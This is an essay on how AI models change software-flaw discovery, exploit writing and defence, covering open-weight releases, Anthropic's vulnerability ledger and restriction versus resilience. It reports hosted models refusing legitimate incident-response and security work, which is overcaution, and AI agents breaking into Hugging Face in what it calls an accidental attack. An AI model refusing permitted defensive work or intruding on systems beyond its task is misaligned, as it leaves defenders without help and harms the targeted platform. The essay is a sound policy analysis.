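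The head start that defenders gained from Mythos Preview's staged release lasted about five months, until the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 produced working attack programs in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai also staged its release, giving the model to selected security partners first and holding back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This gave the partners some warning, but few organisations can repair much software in two weeks.

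Five months may not be enough either, because defence also takes several steps. Somebody has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and write a fix, and then every user has to install it. If, to use invented numbers, confirming a flaw takes one month, fixing it takes two, and most users need another three to install the fix, the process takes six months even when AI finds the flaw instantly. Attackers with an open-weight model would then have a month to exploit the flaw before most users have installed the fix.

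Some dangers may have no good defence, however much people prepare. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with an AI model that predicts protein shapes. Even a somewhat stronger model might not make it easy to find a cure. Heim and Pilz suggest that governments should be ready to delay the spread of capabilities that create such dangers, for example by controlling access to computing power.

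Limits on computing power are better suited to slowing the developers of very large models than to stopping people who run small ones, because small models can do harm with little computing power. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) compared several kinds of digital fraud and disinformation with ordinary work, such as transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures, and found that the ordinary work needed more computing power. A limit strict enough to stop the harmful uses would therefore stop the legitimate ones too.

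### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

AI has made it much easier for defenders to find software flaws. On one academic test, language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The steps after finding a flaw have not sped up nearly as much.

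Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports the security firm VulnCheck's breakdown of the figures for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All findings Anthropic reports | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
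| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

By this count, maintainers, the people who look after each program, had fixed only about 4 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and the gap was growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic added 11,813 findings in the eight weeks to 2 November and marked 15 more as fixed.

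Human labour is the bottleneck. In early October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which its reviewers had checked about 6,000. It has since offered maintainers free scans, but this shifts some of the checking to them, and they are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Six described real but minor ones, and nine still awaited a decision. The models' severity ratings also tend to be too high. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both, Claude classed 91.5 per cent as high or critical severity, while maintainers classed only 51.3 per cent that way.

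The ledger probably understates how quickly defenders fix flaws. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, while the ledger listed 202. More than half of the flaws still unpatched in November had been added to the ledger since September, so some maintainers may have had little time to fix them. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a newer tally of 629 confirmed fixes out of 5,087 flaws, or about 12 per cent.

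*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out what large companies fix in their own products. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Anthropic reports that Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Well-staffed companies therefore seem to be protecting their products better now that flaws are easier to find, while volunteer projects fall behind, a gap similar to the one between well-defended and poorly defended organisations.

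An unfixed flaw helps attackers only if they find it too. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Either few of the flaws were useful to attackers or the fixes came in time. But duplicate entries in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding the flaws before they are fixed. Some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans reported twice.

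Anthropic sees independent rediscovery of flaws becoming more common. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) therefore gives maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw, for reports made from January 2027. Anthropic accepts that this may put more pressure on maintainers, and promises to supply a fix with each report where it can and to agree longer timetables for software that is hard to update.

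Defenders can save labour by removing code that attackers could reach, instead of repairing its flaws one by one. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's use of Claude for this in 25 open-source projects. Deleting an unused feature also removes any flaws in it that nobody has found yet.

In biology, defenders also face slow physical steps. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Clinical trials and manufacturing took most of that time, so an AI system that designed the vaccine in a minute would have saved at most a few days.

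There is stronger evidence that AI speeds up investigations of cyberattacks. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes this as an accidental attack from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI helped detect the intrusion and then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

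### Restricting AI or preparing for attacks

The first models Hugging Face tried refused to do that analysis. Its investigators had to submit real attack data, and the hosted models' safeguards could not distinguish the investigators from an attacker. They ran an open-weight model on their own machines instead. Another team reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had refused its requests for security work. Registration schemes can reduce such refusals, but only for organisations that sign up before an emergency. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards, and advises defenders to have a suitable model ready in advance.

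Restrictions also have other drawbacks. AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models, including privacy, adaptation to specialised tasks and safety research that needs access to a model's weights. A ban on these models would sacrifice those benefits and help the companies that sell closed models. Lawfare cites an anonymous source who says that leading AI companies or their allies lobby the American government for such a ban every three to five months. Their commercial motive is a reason to want independent evidence for their warnings, though it does not make the warnings wrong.

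David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued in July 2026 that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models will do, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His argument is strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have. Safeguards on those abilities still stop attackers who cannot run a large model themselves, but also send legitimate customers elsewhere. For an ability that no open-weight model has yet, the same safeguards give defenders months to prepare.

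So far, the spread of advanced hacking ability has not led to an obvious disaster. Blanco reports that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attack publicly linked to it. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of linked attacks is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

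In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad portfolio of defences and call resilience its most neglected part. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as backups, spare hospital capacity and emergency plans. They expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than AI's capabilities do. If so, attackers will also need time to turn a new capability into harm.

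Resilience does not depend on any developer withholding a model, so it keeps working after an open-weight release. It also helps with natural epidemics and ordinary computer failures. But millions of organisations have to spend money and staff time on it and accept slower procedures, whether or not an attack ever comes. The human limits that Kapoor and colleagues emphasise slow defenders too, as the backlog in Anthropic's ledger suggests. A restriction, by contrast, can take effect as soon as a few companies adopt it.

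Resilience makes most sense against frequent attacks that each do limited damage, such as ransomware, because victims can recover and defenders can learn from each attempt. The case for restriction is strongest where a single successful attack could kill very large numbers of people before a vaccine or other defence was ready. Among legitimate users, such restrictions would mostly hinder biologists, whose work on vaccines and treatments is part of the defence.
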